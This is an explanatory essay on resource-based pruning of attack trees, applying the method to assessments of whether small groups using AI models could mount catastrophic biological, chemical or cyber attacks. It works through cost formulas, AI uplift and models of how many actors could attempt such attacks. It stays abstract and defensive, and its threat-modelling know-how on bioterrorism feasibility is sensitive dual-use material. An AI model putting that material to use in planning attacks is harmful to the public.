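# Resource-Based Threat Pruning in Catastrophic Misuse Risk Assessment

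## What it means to discard an attack path an adversary cannot afford

Resource-based threat pruning is a step in risk assessment. The analyst lists the ways someone could carry out an attack, estimates the money, skill, time, people and equipment each one requires, and drops those that require more than a given adversary has. Security engineers developed the method for buildings and computer systems. Assessors use much the same reasoning to judge whether a small group with an AI model could carry out a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack.

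*Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis* (Ingoldsby, 2009, last revised 2021) uses the example of burgling a suburban house with an attached garage. A thief could enter through a door, a window, the garage, a wall, the roof, the chimney or the floor, or could talk the resident into opening up. Suppose the thief is a juvenile delinquent with $50 to spend and limited technical skills. Tunnelling under the house would cost too much and be too difficult, so the analyst excludes it from the attacks this thief might attempt, even though it remains physically possible.

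### The terms and the rule

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps. The goal, such as getting into a house, goes at the top. The analyst lists the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks those down in turn, stopping when the entries are simple enough for an expert to estimate their cost. An OR joins alternatives, such as the door and the window, any one of which is enough. An AND joins steps that are all required, such as getting into the garage and then from the garage into the house. An attack path is a complete set of steps that achieves the goal. Ingoldsby calls this an "attack scenario" and requires the set to be minimal, so that the attack fails if the attacker leaves out any step.

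Analysts assign resource requirements to the lowest steps of the tree, because the attacker interacts with the target only at those steps. Some requirements can be measured, so two people who price the same equipment in several shops will get similar figures. Others, such as skill, are ratings that an expert assigns. Ingoldsby's sample 1-to-100 scale for computer attacks puts an average office employee between 10 and 20, a senior IT professional between 40 and 50, and a world-class expert between 60 and 70. He accepts that experts will disagree about such ratings.

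The other half of the comparison is the adversary profile, a stated set of limits on what one class of attacker has, such as money, time and skill. *Understanding Risk Through Attack Tree Analysis* (2003), from Ingoldsby's Canadian company Amenaza Technologies, gives two profiles for the house. The juvenile has $50 and a skill rating of 25, and will accept a 50% risk of arrest. A professional cat burglar has $5,000 and a skill rating of 70, but will accept only a 10% risk. Three paths remain for the juvenile, all of which involve smashing something, while the cat burglar's attacks are stealthy. More money and skill do not simply lengthen the list of paths, because the professional is much less willing to go to jail.

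The pruning rule itself is short: remove a path if any one resource it needs exceeds the budget for that resource in the profile. A path that costs $10 and takes an afternoon still goes if it calls for a skill rating of 60 and the adversary's rating is 25. (How costs combine along a path depends on the resource, since an attacker spends money once but can reuse a skill.)

A path is therefore out of reach only for a particular attacker. Carnegie Mellon University (2017) gives a formula for security claims of this kind: "Secure against attacker A with resources R with probability P under conditions C". A pruned tree specifies the attacker and the resources, but it represents the probability much more crudely, as zero for every path removed and above zero for every path kept.

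### Why analysts prune

Attack trees are compact, but the lists of paths they generate can be enormous. The numbers of paths below a node add up at an OR and multiply at an AND, because an AND lets the attacker combine any way of doing one step with any way of doing the others. Ingoldsby's example is an AND over five subtrees with 15 scenarios each, which gives 15^5 = 759,375 scenarios. An OR over the same subtrees would give 75. He knows of one real tree, for critical infrastructure, with tens of billions of scenarios.

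A list like that is too long to read, and pruning shortens it quickly. Ingoldsby writes that it is not unusual for pruning to eliminate 75% of the hypothetical attacks as impossible. Amenaza Technologies' *Introduction to Pruning*, a demonstration on the company's website, considers a "script kiddie" (an unskilled hacker who relies on other people's programs) with modest computer skills and at most $100 to spend per attack. Those limits reduce the list from over 500 scenarios to about 40, a cut of roughly 92%.

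Both figures come from Amenaza, which sells SecurITree, the program in the demonstration, and employs Ingoldsby as its chief technical architect. He cites no data for the 75%, which seems to be a remark from experience. A weak adversary plausibly lacks the resources for most of the listed paths, but removing most of the paths doesn't necessarily remove most of the risk. Ingoldsby warns that the number of scenarios is a poor indication of how secure a system is. Adding a sound control can increase that number, because every way of defeating the control combines with every older way in. We therefore can't tell from the 92% figure whether the discarded paths carry almost none of the risk or most of it.

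Analysts with no product to sell also have trouble with the size of attack trees. According to *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees* (2014), including unrealistic attackers can make a tree so large that its users reject it, while including too few attackers can leave the study incomplete. The study's procedure keeps a malevolent attacker in the tree when the analyst is unsure whether he has the access an attack requires. Ingoldsby's plain pruning rule doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty.

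### Where the method came from

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which engineers devised in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile to work out how a component's failure affects the whole system. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of the field, traces their use in security to Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994. Weiss also proposed the first simple procedure for calculating values from the bottom of a tree to the top. Salter, Saydjari and colleagues introduced the name "attack trees" in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998), although later writers often credit only one of the co-authors, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Some of the early history is hard to recover because much of the work was secret. The 1998 paper grew out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, and Amenaza Technologies' *Attack Tree Origins* dates the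 invention to the late 1980s or early 1990s, probably inside an intelligence agency.

The idea of pruning dates back to at least 1998, when Salter and colleagues described adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and advised defenders to consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit those resources and the adversary's objectives. Schneier (1999) brought the method to a wide readership of programmers in *Attack Trees*. In his example, he assigns a cost to each way of opening a safe and keeps only the attacks that cost less than $100,000.

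Schneier sets the threshold at $100,000 because the contents of the safe may be worth only that much. The threshold therefore reflects what a thief could gain, not what the thief could pay. That is sensible for theft, but it doesn't help with an attacker who wants the damage for its own sake. Schneier does note that terrorists may be willing to die for their goal and that the attacker's characteristics determine which parts of the attack tree matter.

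Another early refinement, described in Schneier's patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, lets the analyst add an entry for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Its estimated cost is low if the analyst has searched for attacks only briefly and high after a long search. Without such an entry, a pruned tree covers only the attacks that someone has imagined.

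### Three criticisms from an advocate

Ingoldsby recommends pruning as a "quick and dirty" first analysis and then criticises it on three counts.

He objects first that the rule treats each resource in isolation, when a real adversary would weigh them together. A path that needs nearly all of an attacker's money, time and skill passes as easily as one that needs hardly any. For the defender, this mostly means wasted effort on attacks that nobody would bother with. The rule errs more dangerously when one resource can replace another. Amenaza's 2003 guide concedes that an attacker can often buy technical skill with money. If an adversary has $5,000 and no relevant skill, and a path costs $1,000 but needs an expert (the numbers are invented), the rule deletes the path for lack of skill, even if $3,000 would hire the expert. Skill can also replace money. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook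 treatment of attack trees, bases its cost estimates on an attacker who hires other people for every task, and notes that the figures might look very different for an attacker who is a skilled intruder himself.

The cutoff is also all-or-nothing. A $50 limit implies that the juvenile is fully willing to spend any sum up to $50 but unable to spend $51. A small error in estimating the cost of a step or the adversary's resources can therefore eliminate a path that should worry the defender. Ingoldsby prefers a curve on which willingness declines gradually as the cost approaches the limit, though he admits that he knows of no research on juvenile delinquents' spending habits that would fix its exact shape. Wrongly removing a path is more serious than wrongly keeping one, because someone will look again at a kept path at the next stage of the assessment, but no one will look again at a removed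 path unless someone reopens the question.

Third, a fixed budget omits motivation, which partly determines how much an adversary will spend. An analyst who sets the budget at what a typical attacker of some class has available may underestimate an unusual one who borrows, sells possessions or recruits helpers. Ingoldsby defends pruning on the grounds that it removes only what an adversary cannot do, however motivated he is. That is true if the budget is the most he could raise, but not if it is an estimate of normal spending.

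### Budgets and costs that move

An attack path that was correctly discarded can become affordable later. Ingoldsby recalls that a network packet scanner (a device for inspecting network traffic) cost around $50,000 in the 1990s, but free software later turned any laptop into a comparable or better one. An adversary with $50 could not have afforded the scanner, but the software removed that equipment cost without the adversary needing more money or skill. Ingoldsby expects quantum computers to have a similar effect on some code-breaking tasks, bringing them within reach of world-class experts first and eventually of ordinary trained professionals. He concludes, as Schneier did in 1999, that analysts have to keep updating their attack trees.

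General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can put previously discarded paths within an adversary's means for many kinds of attack at once. Their effect is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with a model than without it. An assessor can enter uplift in the attack tree as a lower resource requirement for a step, or in the adversary's profile as more skill. Both methods give the same result, and a path that was narrowly ruled out may now be feasible. A profile such as "little training, $50" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which tools the adversary can use and as of what date.

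### When one path outweighs the rest

Ingoldsby calculates risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by its impact. Pruning an attack path in effect sets its probability to zero, which makes its risk zero however large the impact. This does little harm when assessing burglaries, since a single break-in can't cost much more than the house and its contents, but the impact of catastrophic misuse has no comparable limit.

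Pruning can leave most of the expected harm out of an assessment. Suppose an analyst keeps nine attack paths, each with a 1% chance per year of causing 100 units of harm, for a combined expected harm of 9 units a year. The analyst discards a tenth path as beyond the adversary's means, but that judgement could be wrong, and the true chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000 per year. If the attack would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 100 units a year, about eleven times that of the nine kept paths combined. The expected harm from the discarded paths is the residual risk, which in this example is about 92% of the total.

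Averages may even understate the problem. Amenaza Technologies' *Creating Secure Systems through Attack Tree Modeling* (2003) compares attacks to meteorites. About 10,000 tonnes of debris falls to Earth each year, and almost all of it burns up harmlessly. The object that wiped out the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago may have weighed 1.5 trillion tonnes. Averaged over the years since, that is some 23,000 tonnes a year, which is not far from the ordinary rate.

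The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the company's main example of a cheap attack with enormous consequences. Its 2003 guide puts the attackers' budget at less than $500,000 and the cost to the United States, including the military response, at over $200 billion, a ratio of 400,000 to one (the guide prints 40,000, a division error). As Ingoldsby tells it, defenders had discounted such an attack because they assumed hijackers wanted to arrive alive, not because they thought attackers lacked the money. The aviation industry had learned this from a long series of hijackings to Cuba, more than 30 of them in 1969 alone. Pilots were instructed to comply, and passenger screening concentrated on guns and other large metal objects. These measures were quite effective for some twenty years, but they depended on an assumed limit to what an attacker would sacrifice. That limit worked like a budget,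 although nobody had written it into a profile, and the attackers of 2001 exceeded it.

Amenaza advises profile writers to include too many adversaries rather than too few, because an assessment that omits a motivated attacker also omits that attacker's risks. The company also suggests running the tree against a few implausible adversaries with extraordinary resources to see how the system would fare.

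## How the pruning is computed

To apply the pruning rule, an analyst must first combine the figures for single steps into a total for each resource along each path.

### Totals along a path

A path's figures need to be calculated only at AND nodes, because at each OR the path uses one alternative and inherits that alternative's figures. Ingoldsby adds up the monetary costs of the steps, because a dollar spent on one step isn't available for the next. The skill required is the maximum across the steps, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can use the same ability on the others. Times are added if the steps follow one another, and the longest is used if they run at once. Some requirements, such as having to be physically present, are yes or no, and a path has such a requirement if any of its steps does.

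In this example, which uses invented numbers, an adversary has $10,000, a skill rating of 4 and 8 weeks. Each of three abstract paths is an AND of two steps, so the adversary must complete both.

| Path | First step | Second step | Money | Skill | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000, skill 3, 3 weeks | $5,000, skill 6, 4 weeks | $9,000 | 6 | 7 weeks in sequence, 4 at once | Cut on skill |
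| B | $8,000, skill 3, 2 weeks | $7,000, skill 3, 3 weeks | $15,000 | 3 | 5 weeks in sequence, 3 at once | Cut on money |
| C | $2,000, skill 2, 5 weeks | $3,000, skill 4, 4 weeks | $5,000 | 4 | 9 weeks in sequence, 5 at once | Cut if in sequence, kept if at once |

Path A is affordable and quick enough, but its second step is too difficult. Path B costs too much in total, although the adversary could afford either step alone, so checking each step separately would miss the problem. Path C takes a week too long if its steps must be done one after the other, but fits easily within the time limit if they can overlap.

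Whether path C is pruned depends on how the times of its steps are combined, and published conventions differ. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, list addition as the general rule but take the maximum in their own case study, where time comes in broad classes such as "less than a week". Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, give the maximum. An analyst who doesn't know whether steps can overlap should probably use the maximum too, since it gives the shorter time and keeps the path for a closer look. However, if one person can't work on both of C's steps at once, finishing in five weeks requires a second person, which a profile with no limit on people doesn't account for.

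Now suppose that $500 of help from an AI model lowers the skill needed for A's second step from 6 to 4. Path A then needs $9,500, a skill rating of 4 and 7 weeks. That is within all three limits, so the path returns to the assessment.

Which step the AI helps with matters as much as how much it helps. A model that made path A's first step trivial would not bring the path within reach, because the second step would still need a skill rating of 6. The second step is A's bottleneck step, the one whose difficulty decides whether the path is within reach. A saving of $5,000, by contrast, brings path B within budget whichever step it comes from. Average AI help across all steps can therefore be a poor guide to whether a path has become feasible.

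Taking the maximum also assumes that every step draws on the same kind of skill. Someone rated 4 in one field may be rated 1 in another, and a single skill rating doesn't show the difference. Fila and Wideł's case study avoids this problem by rating cybersecurity, technical and social skills separately.

### The most damage a budget can buy

Knowing which paths an adversary can afford still leaves open how much harm the same money could do. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, turn this into an optimisation problem:

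maximise Σ S(x, v) · d(v) over all nodes v, subject to Σ x(v) · c(v) ≤ U over the lowest steps.

Here x records which steps the attacker carries out, so x(v) is 1 if step v is taken and 0 otherwise. S(x, v) is 1 if those steps achieve node v and 0 otherwise. The damage at node v is d(v), the cost of step v is c(v), and the budget is U. Damage can occur at any node in the tree, because an attack that fails to reach its goal may still destroy something on the way.

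Their small example is a factory. The owner loses $200,000 if an attacker stops production, either with a cyberattack or by destroying the production robot. The cyberattack costs the attacker 1 (the costs have no unit). To destroy the robot, the attacker must break in, which costs 2 and does $10,000 of damage, and then sabotage it, which costs 3. Losing the robot adds $100,000 to the owner's loss.

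| Budget | Greatest possible damage | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | Cyberattack |
| 3 | $210,000 | Cyberattack and break-in |
| 5 | $310,000 | Break-in and sabotage |

These three attacks, together with doing nothing, form the cost-damage Pareto front. An attack is on the front if no other attack does at least as much damage for the same money or less, ignoring exact ties. The first unit of spending buys $200,000 of damage, the next two add only $10,000 between them, and the two after that add another $100,000. With a budget of 4, an analyst would put the worst case at $210,000, but one more unit would raise it by almost half. The front shows where such jumps lie, which a list of kept and discarded paths does not. If there is a large jump just above the assumed budget, the estimate behind that budget is worth rechecking.

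Finding the most damaging attack is computationally hard. A tree with n steps allows 2^n combinations of them, and the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. In the knapsack problem, someone packs a bag with the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. A tree with only independent steps under its goal is a knapsack problem in which each step's cost is its weight and its damage is its value. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use this to prove that deciding whether any attack within the budget does at least a given amount of damage is NP-complete. The problem is NP-complete even for true trees, in which no step feeds more than one branch. A computer can check a proposed attack quickly, but nobody knows a method for deciding the question quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

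In practice a true tree is often manageable. The method starts at the lowest steps and works upwards. At each node it keeps a list of partial attacks, recording each one's cost, its damage so far and whether it has achieved that node. To build this list, it combines the lists from the node's children and deletes any partial attack that is already over budget. Then it deletes any that another matches or beats on all three entries.

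The third entry is needed for steps like the factory sabotage, which costs 3 and does no damage by itself. Comparing only cost and damage would discard that step and miss the $310,000 attack. Deleting a partial attack because of its cost is safe, since further steps can only add to that cost, but a partial attack that has done little damage so far may still be part of the most damaging one.

The bottom-up method found the whole front in 0.044 seconds on a published 22-step tree of attacks on a sensor network that tracks giant pandas. Checking all of the roughly four million combinations took 34 hours. The worst case is still exponential. If each step costs twice as much as the one before and does twice the damage, every combination is on the front, so none can be discarded.

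Working upwards gives wrong answers when one step serves several branches, because the method counts that step's cost once for each branch. For trees with shared steps, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising over yes-or-no choices. Each node gets a single variable, which equals 1 if the attacker achieves it, so the cost of a shared step counts only once. The variable for an AND can't exceed that of any of its children, and the variable for an OR can't exceed the sum of its children's. A solver searches for the best combination that obeys these limits.

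Their second case study, a data server behind a firewall, shows that path-by-path pruning can understate the damage if it considers only minimal paths, even when its list of feasible paths is correct. Five attacks were on the front, and a search restricted to minimal paths would have found only one. Of the other four, one does damage without reaching the attacker's goal, and three reach the goal and include extra steps that do further harm.

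The result changes again if steps can fail. Suppose the factory break-in works 90% of the time, the sabotage 40% and the cyberattack 20%, and the attacker pays for each attempt whether or not it works. The break-in and sabotage then do $117,000 of damage on average (the paper's figure of 112 comes from swapping two probabilities). Adding the cyberattack as a backup raises the cost to 6 and the average damage to about $143,000. The backup would add no damage if every step were certain to work. An attacker who can afford more than the cheapest path can therefore buy a better chance of success, which a simple affordability test does not account for. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga left open how to handle uncertain success and shared steps together.

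### Several resources at once

Fila and Wideł extend the same idea to any number of resources. One attack dominates another if it needs no more of any resource and less of at least one. Their method combines the requirements node by node, using the appropriate rule for each resource, and keeps only the combinations that no other combination dominates.

Their case study is a tree with 68 nodes for a customer who wants an electricity meter to record less than the household uses. It has 33 attack strategies and five resources. With no countermeasures in place, the 33 strategies come down to four sets of requirements:

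| Money | Cybersecurity skill | Technical skill | Social skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | Basic | Advanced | None | Under a week |
| None | None | Basic | Expert | Under a week |
| None | None | None | Expert | Under six months |
| None | None | Advanced | Basic | Under six months |

An analyst can test an adversary profile by comparing it with just these four rows. A profile that falls short of every row also falls short of all 33 strategies, since each of the others needs at least as much of every resource as one of the four. Money alone is a poor guide because three of the rows cost nothing, so an analyst looking for the cheapest attack would overlook the €14 one, the only one open to a customer with no social skill. Thorough background checks on new employees eliminated the fourth row, but adding two more countermeasures left the other three in place.

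Pruning by dominance requires care when attacks differ in how much harm they do. The five resources in the meter study don't include harm, which is reasonable when every strategy ends in the same false reading. In an assessment of catastrophic misuse, one path may need more of every resource than another but kill a thousand times as many people, so discarding it as redundant would be a serious mistake. Ingoldsby's version, which he calls scenario reduction, avoids this by dropping a scenario only if another needs no more resources, benefits the attacker at least as much and harms the victim at least as much. This cut one tree of attacks on Microsoft Windows from 800 scenarios to 14. The reduced list may no longer show how an attacker would proceed, but it should still show whether that part of the tree poses a risk.

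The savings shrink as the analyst adds resources, because a path is less likely to be worse than another on all of them. In one of Fila and Wideł's tests, on a generated tree with 47 nodes and random values, four undominated sets of requirements remained with three resources and 378 with seven. They also construct trees in which the number of undominated sets doubles with every two resources added.

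Counting a shared step more than once also distorts these totals, and can prune attacks that an adversary could carry out. Fila and Wideł describe a tree for stealing money from a bank account, in which a single action can supply two things the thief needs. If the calculation counts that action twice, the quickest attack appears to take 135 units of time, but counting it once shows that another attack takes 125. An adversary with 130 units could carry out that attack, yet the double count would remove every path in the tree. Access to an AI model raises the same issue if it helps with several steps, since the attacker may need to obtain it only once.

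### Exact limits and safe bounds

The calculations so far determine which attacks an adversary has the resources to carry out. Another line of work estimates whether an attack would be profitable, and models an attacker who decides what to try next after seeing whether the last attempt worked. Giving this attacker a limited budget may make the model more realistic, but it also makes it much more complicated, even in the three simplest cases (a single step, one AND and one OR). The results are also reliable only if the analyst knows very precisely how much the attacker stands to gain, and expert estimates are probably not precise enough. Failure-free models ignore the budget and assume that a failed step doesn't stop the attacker. They are easier to compute and seem just as useful.

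A model that assumes attackers have unlimited money is less realistic, but it can be good enough for ruling out attacks. In an invented example, a step costs $1,000, works half the time and can be repeated, and success is worth $10,000. An attacker with $3,000 can try up to three times and expects to gain $7,000. An attacker with unlimited money, who keeps trying until the step works, expects to gain $8,000. The second figure overstates the first attacker's expected gain, but it is an upper bound for any budget. If success were worth only $1,500, even the attacker with unlimited money would expect to lose $500, so the attack wouldn't pay for anyone. This conclusion holds without any estimate of the budget, provided that the tree includes every reasonable step.

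Niitsoo (2010) argues that assuming a rational attacker gives an upper bound on the attacker's gain, because irrational choices only reduce it. If the attacker also chooses steps in what Niitsoo calls a goal-oriented way, the time needed to compute the best expected gain grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

For catastrophic misuse, the maximum damage that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga calculate is more useful than a bound on profit, since it covers every combination of steps the budget allows, whatever the attacker's motive. Bounds on profit don't transfer well because an irrational attacker may hurt his own interests and still do enormous harm to everyone else, and someone who wants the harm for its own sake won't be put off by a financial loss.

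The reasoning behind the bounds does transfer. An analyst can safely discard a path if, for at least one resource, the lowest credible estimate of what the path needs exceeds the highest credible estimate of what the adversary has. Errors then mostly leave too many paths in the assessment, which is less serious than discarding a feasible one. The list will be longer, and when the estimates are very uncertain the analyst may be able to discard hardly anything, but a short list based on guesses about resource needs would be worse.

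### Softer limits and uncertain costs

Ingoldsby uses a utility curve for each resource instead of a hard cutoff. The curve starts at 1, when a path needs none of the resource, and falls to 0 at the most the adversary could provide. The adversary hardly minds using more of the resource where the curve is nearly flat, but would need a much larger reward to do so where it is steep.

Ingoldsby scores a path by multiplying the values from the curves. In his running example, one way of burgling a house costs a juvenile delinquent $25 and scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for skill and 0.95 for the risk of being noticed, which gives 0.77 overall. Another costs $30 and scores 0.69 overall. He rejected a weighted average because lacking a single resource is enough to prevent an attack, and an average can hide that. Multiplying avoids this because one value near zero brings the score close to zero.

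Multiplying the scores can give a low result even when the attacker has plenty of every resource. Five resources that each score 0.9, for example, give only 0.59. Ingoldsby therefore suggests the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. It gives the two burglaries 0.92 and 0.88 (he prints 0.577 for the second by mistake) and makes models with different numbers of resources easier to compare.

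Utility curves help rank the paths within an adversary's limits, but a path beyond those limits still scores zero. If a limit is set too low, a curve therefore removes the same paths as a hard cut. Ingoldsby thinks the limits must be correct to within at least an order of magnitude. Even that leaves a lot of room for error, since an adversary assumed to have $10,000 could have nearly $100,000, enough to pay for path B six times over. His example of underestimating an adversary is the German Enigma cipher. The German military was right that no group of people could break it by reasoning alone, but didn't foresee that the Allies would use machines.

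Other methods account for uncertainty about what the steps cost. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) replaces single values with fuzzy numbers, which describe how plausible each possible value is. A common type is the triangular fuzzy number, which has a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. Suppose (again with invented figures) that path B's first step costs between $5,000 and $10,000, most plausibly $8,000, and its second between $4,500 and $9,000, most plausibly $7,000. The whole path then costs between $9,500 and $19,000, most plausibly $15,000. With a budget of $10,000, an analyst who prunes on the most plausible cost removes the path, while one who prunes on the lowest cost keeps it, because $9,500 is within the budget.

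ORs are harder to handle because they require taking the minimum of two costs, and the minimum of two triangular numbers isn't generally triangular. The 2024 study defines the calculation rigorously and gives an algorithm for true trees whose running time is proportional to the tree's size.

Sometimes an analyst has no figure for a step. Buldas and colleagues dispute the common belief that small, concrete steps are easier to estimate than whole attacks. Companies often have statistics on a broad type of attack, such as card skimming, but not on one technical variant of it. The standard calculation can't use them because it needs a value for every lowest-level step before it can begin.

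Buldas and colleagues treat every value in the tree as an unknown and write down the constraints on it. Some constraints come from the structure of the tree, such as the rule that the cost of an AND node is the sum of the costs of its steps. Others come from historical data or from experts, who may know only that one attack is more common than another. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If no such values exist, the method can identify a smallest set of conflicting constraints or find the values that come closest to satisfying them all.

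Known totals can determine unknown costs or set bounds on them. If an AND node costs $9,000 and one of its two steps costs $4,000, the other must cost $5,000. If the cheapest way of achieving an OR node costs $9,000, every alternative under it costs at least that much, which gives the lower bound that safe pruning requires. Often, though, many sets of values fit the constraints. Buldas and colleagues argue that any consistent set is better than none, because it lets the analyst start testing what-if questions. An analyst deciding whether to discard a path should be more cautious and use the lowest cost that the constraints allow, even if the solver returns a higher one.

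## Conditions under which a discarded path can stay discarded

Safe pruning requires comparing the fewest resources a path could need with the most the adversary could have. AI assistance makes this comparison harder because it is also uncertain how much a model could reduce the resources needed.

### The soundness test

For a resource such as money, discarding a path is sound if

C_min / R_max > B_max.

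Here C_min is the lowest plausible cost of the path without AI, R_max is the largest plausible factor by which AI could reduce that cost, and B_max is the largest plausible budget.

Suppose a path costs at least $200,000 and the adversary can raise at most $30,000 (the figures here and in the worked examples below are invented). If AI could reduce the cost fivefold at most, the path would still cost at least $40,000, so the analyst can discard it. If a tenfold reduction is plausible, the path might cost only $20,000 and has to stay in the assessment. The break-even reduction is 200,000 / 30,000, or about 6.7. This number is often the most useful one, because the analyst then needs to decide only whether a larger reduction is plausible, without estimating its exact size.

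The test is strict because errors in the three estimates multiply. If each is wrong by a factor of two in the adversary's favour, the comparison is off by a factor of eight. An analyst who relies on best guesses can miss this. If those guesses are that the same path costs $300,000, that AI reduces costs threefold and that the adversary has $10,000, the path appears to cost ten times what the adversary can pay. With the tenfold reduction as the worst case, the same path fails the test.

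Division makes sense for money and time, but not for skill ratings, since a rating of 60 doesn't mean twice as much skill as a rating of 30. For skill, the analyst should compare the least skill the path could require, given the best available AI help, with the most skill the adversary could have.

### How a cut expires

A cut that passes the test today may fail it next year. A simple way to estimate when is to split the path's cost into a part that AI can reduce and a part that it can't:

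cost after t years = F + V / g^t

F is the fixed part, V is the reducible part today, and g is the factor by which the reducible part falls each year.

Suppose a path has $20,000 of fixed cost and $180,000 of reducible cost, the adversary has $30,000, and the reducible cost falls fivefold each year. The path costs $200,000 today, $56,000 after one year and $27,200 after two. The adversary can afford it once the reducible cost has fallen to $10,000, an 18-fold reduction that takes ln 18 / ln 5, or about 1.8 years. An analyst who reviews the assessment every two years would notice the change slightly too late.

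Now suppose that $35,000 of the $200,000 is fixed. The path costs $68,000 after one year, $41,600 after two and about $36,300 after three, but never less than $35,000. An adversary with $30,000 can never afford it, however good the AI becomes.

The speed of AI progress therefore matters less than one might expect. If the reducible part of the first path only halved each year, the path would take 4.2 years to become affordable instead of 1.8, but it would still get there. The rate determines the date, while the fixed part determines whether there is a date at all. (The fivefold rate is invented, though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly in practice, and an adversary limited to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, usually gets a capability somewhat later than customers of the leading companies.)

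What belongs in the fixed part is an empirical question. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. Physical work and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing, remain substantial barriers. That is a reason to count most laboratory work as fixed for now. But the paper also describes AI systems that direct laboratory robots, so some of what is fixed today may become reducible.

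Fixed costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, as when free software replaced Ingoldsby's $50,000 packet scanner. An analyst who excludes a path because of its fixed costs should therefore use their lowest plausible value over the period the assessment covers. In the example, fixed costs of $35,000 exceed the $30,000 budget by only $5,000.

### Why the typical adversary is a poor guide

The test uses the largest plausible budget, which in a large class of attackers can be far above the typical one.

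Suppose there are 10,000 potential attackers and their budgets follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities such as income in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The median budget is $5,000, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the budget, called sigma, is 1.5. The fraction who can afford a path of cost C is

1 − Φ( ln(C / 5,000) / 1.5 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

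A $100,000 path costs twenty times the median actor's budget, yet about 229 of the 10,000 actors can afford it. If AI reduces the cost to $20,000, about 1,780 can. That is still four times the median budget, so an assessment based on the median actor would discard the path both before and after the change and miss a nearly eightfold increase in the number of actors who can afford it. An assessment based on the mean budget, about $15,400, would do the same.

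These counts depend heavily on how unequal the budgets are. With the same median, about 14 actors can afford the $100,000 path if sigma is 1, and about 670 can if sigma is 2. An analyst who knows the typical budget well but the spread only vaguely can't reliably estimate how many actors a cut covers. In the original population, roughly one actor in 10,000 would have more than $1.3 million, which is closer to the figure the soundness test requires.

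Having the resources for an attack is different from wanting to carry one out. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models both. He estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer viruses today, and that 981,000 could if AI systems became good enough at coaching laboratory work and planning operations, though both figures are very uncertain. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but his estimate of the risk rises less, partly because he assumes that people with less training are also less likely to try.

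Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask in *Who Should We Fear More* whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. They treat an attack as a chain of steps, all of which the actor must complete. The chance of completing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. In their model, the likely perpetrator is still a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

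A simplified version with two groups shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 |

When an attack requires four steps, a successful one would probably come from a strong actor. If a new tool eliminates one step, a successful attack would more likely come from a weak actor. The tool hardly helps strong actors, because they were already likely to complete that step.

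The four-step row also shows how a hard cutoff can miss a group's combined risk. Each weak actor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which an analyst might reasonably round down to zero for a single person, but the expected number of successes across the whole group is one.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the actor most. Suppose each of the 10,000 weak actors has a 10% chance at each of three steps but a one-in-a-million chance at the fourth. Even if AI made the first three steps certain to succeed, the expected number of actors who complete all four would be 0.01.

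Researchers disagree about whether AI help with only some of the steps is enough to matter. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that a protein-design model could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack. They cite Sandberg and Nelson's result against Peppin and colleagues, who, according to Qureshi and colleagues, think a biological tool must affect the whole chain by itself before it adds meaningful risk. Easing several steps in effect shortens the chain, but that helps weak actors much less if one of the remaining steps is very hard. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and showing that four steps could become easier doesn't establish how hard the other three are.

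Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that there is such a step. For a novel agent to cause a global catastrophe, its developer would have to find out how it spreads in the real world, which he estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the preceding steps. He thinks AI can't remove this obstacle because the missing information is in the environment and can't be obtained by reasoning about the agent. If he is right, this part of the cost belongs in F and is large enough to exclude weak actors however far the other costs fall.

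Montague says he argues from theory because empirical data are lacking, so his multipliers are judgements rather than measurements. His conclusion also covers only novel agents that spread widely by themselves. An analyst who uses his argument to discard such a path should use the lowest credible estimate of how hard the step is, and shouldn't extend the conclusion to less harmful attacks.

### Substitution, shared steps and pooling

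The soundness test can also give the wrong result when the analyst applies it to one resource, path or adversary at a time.

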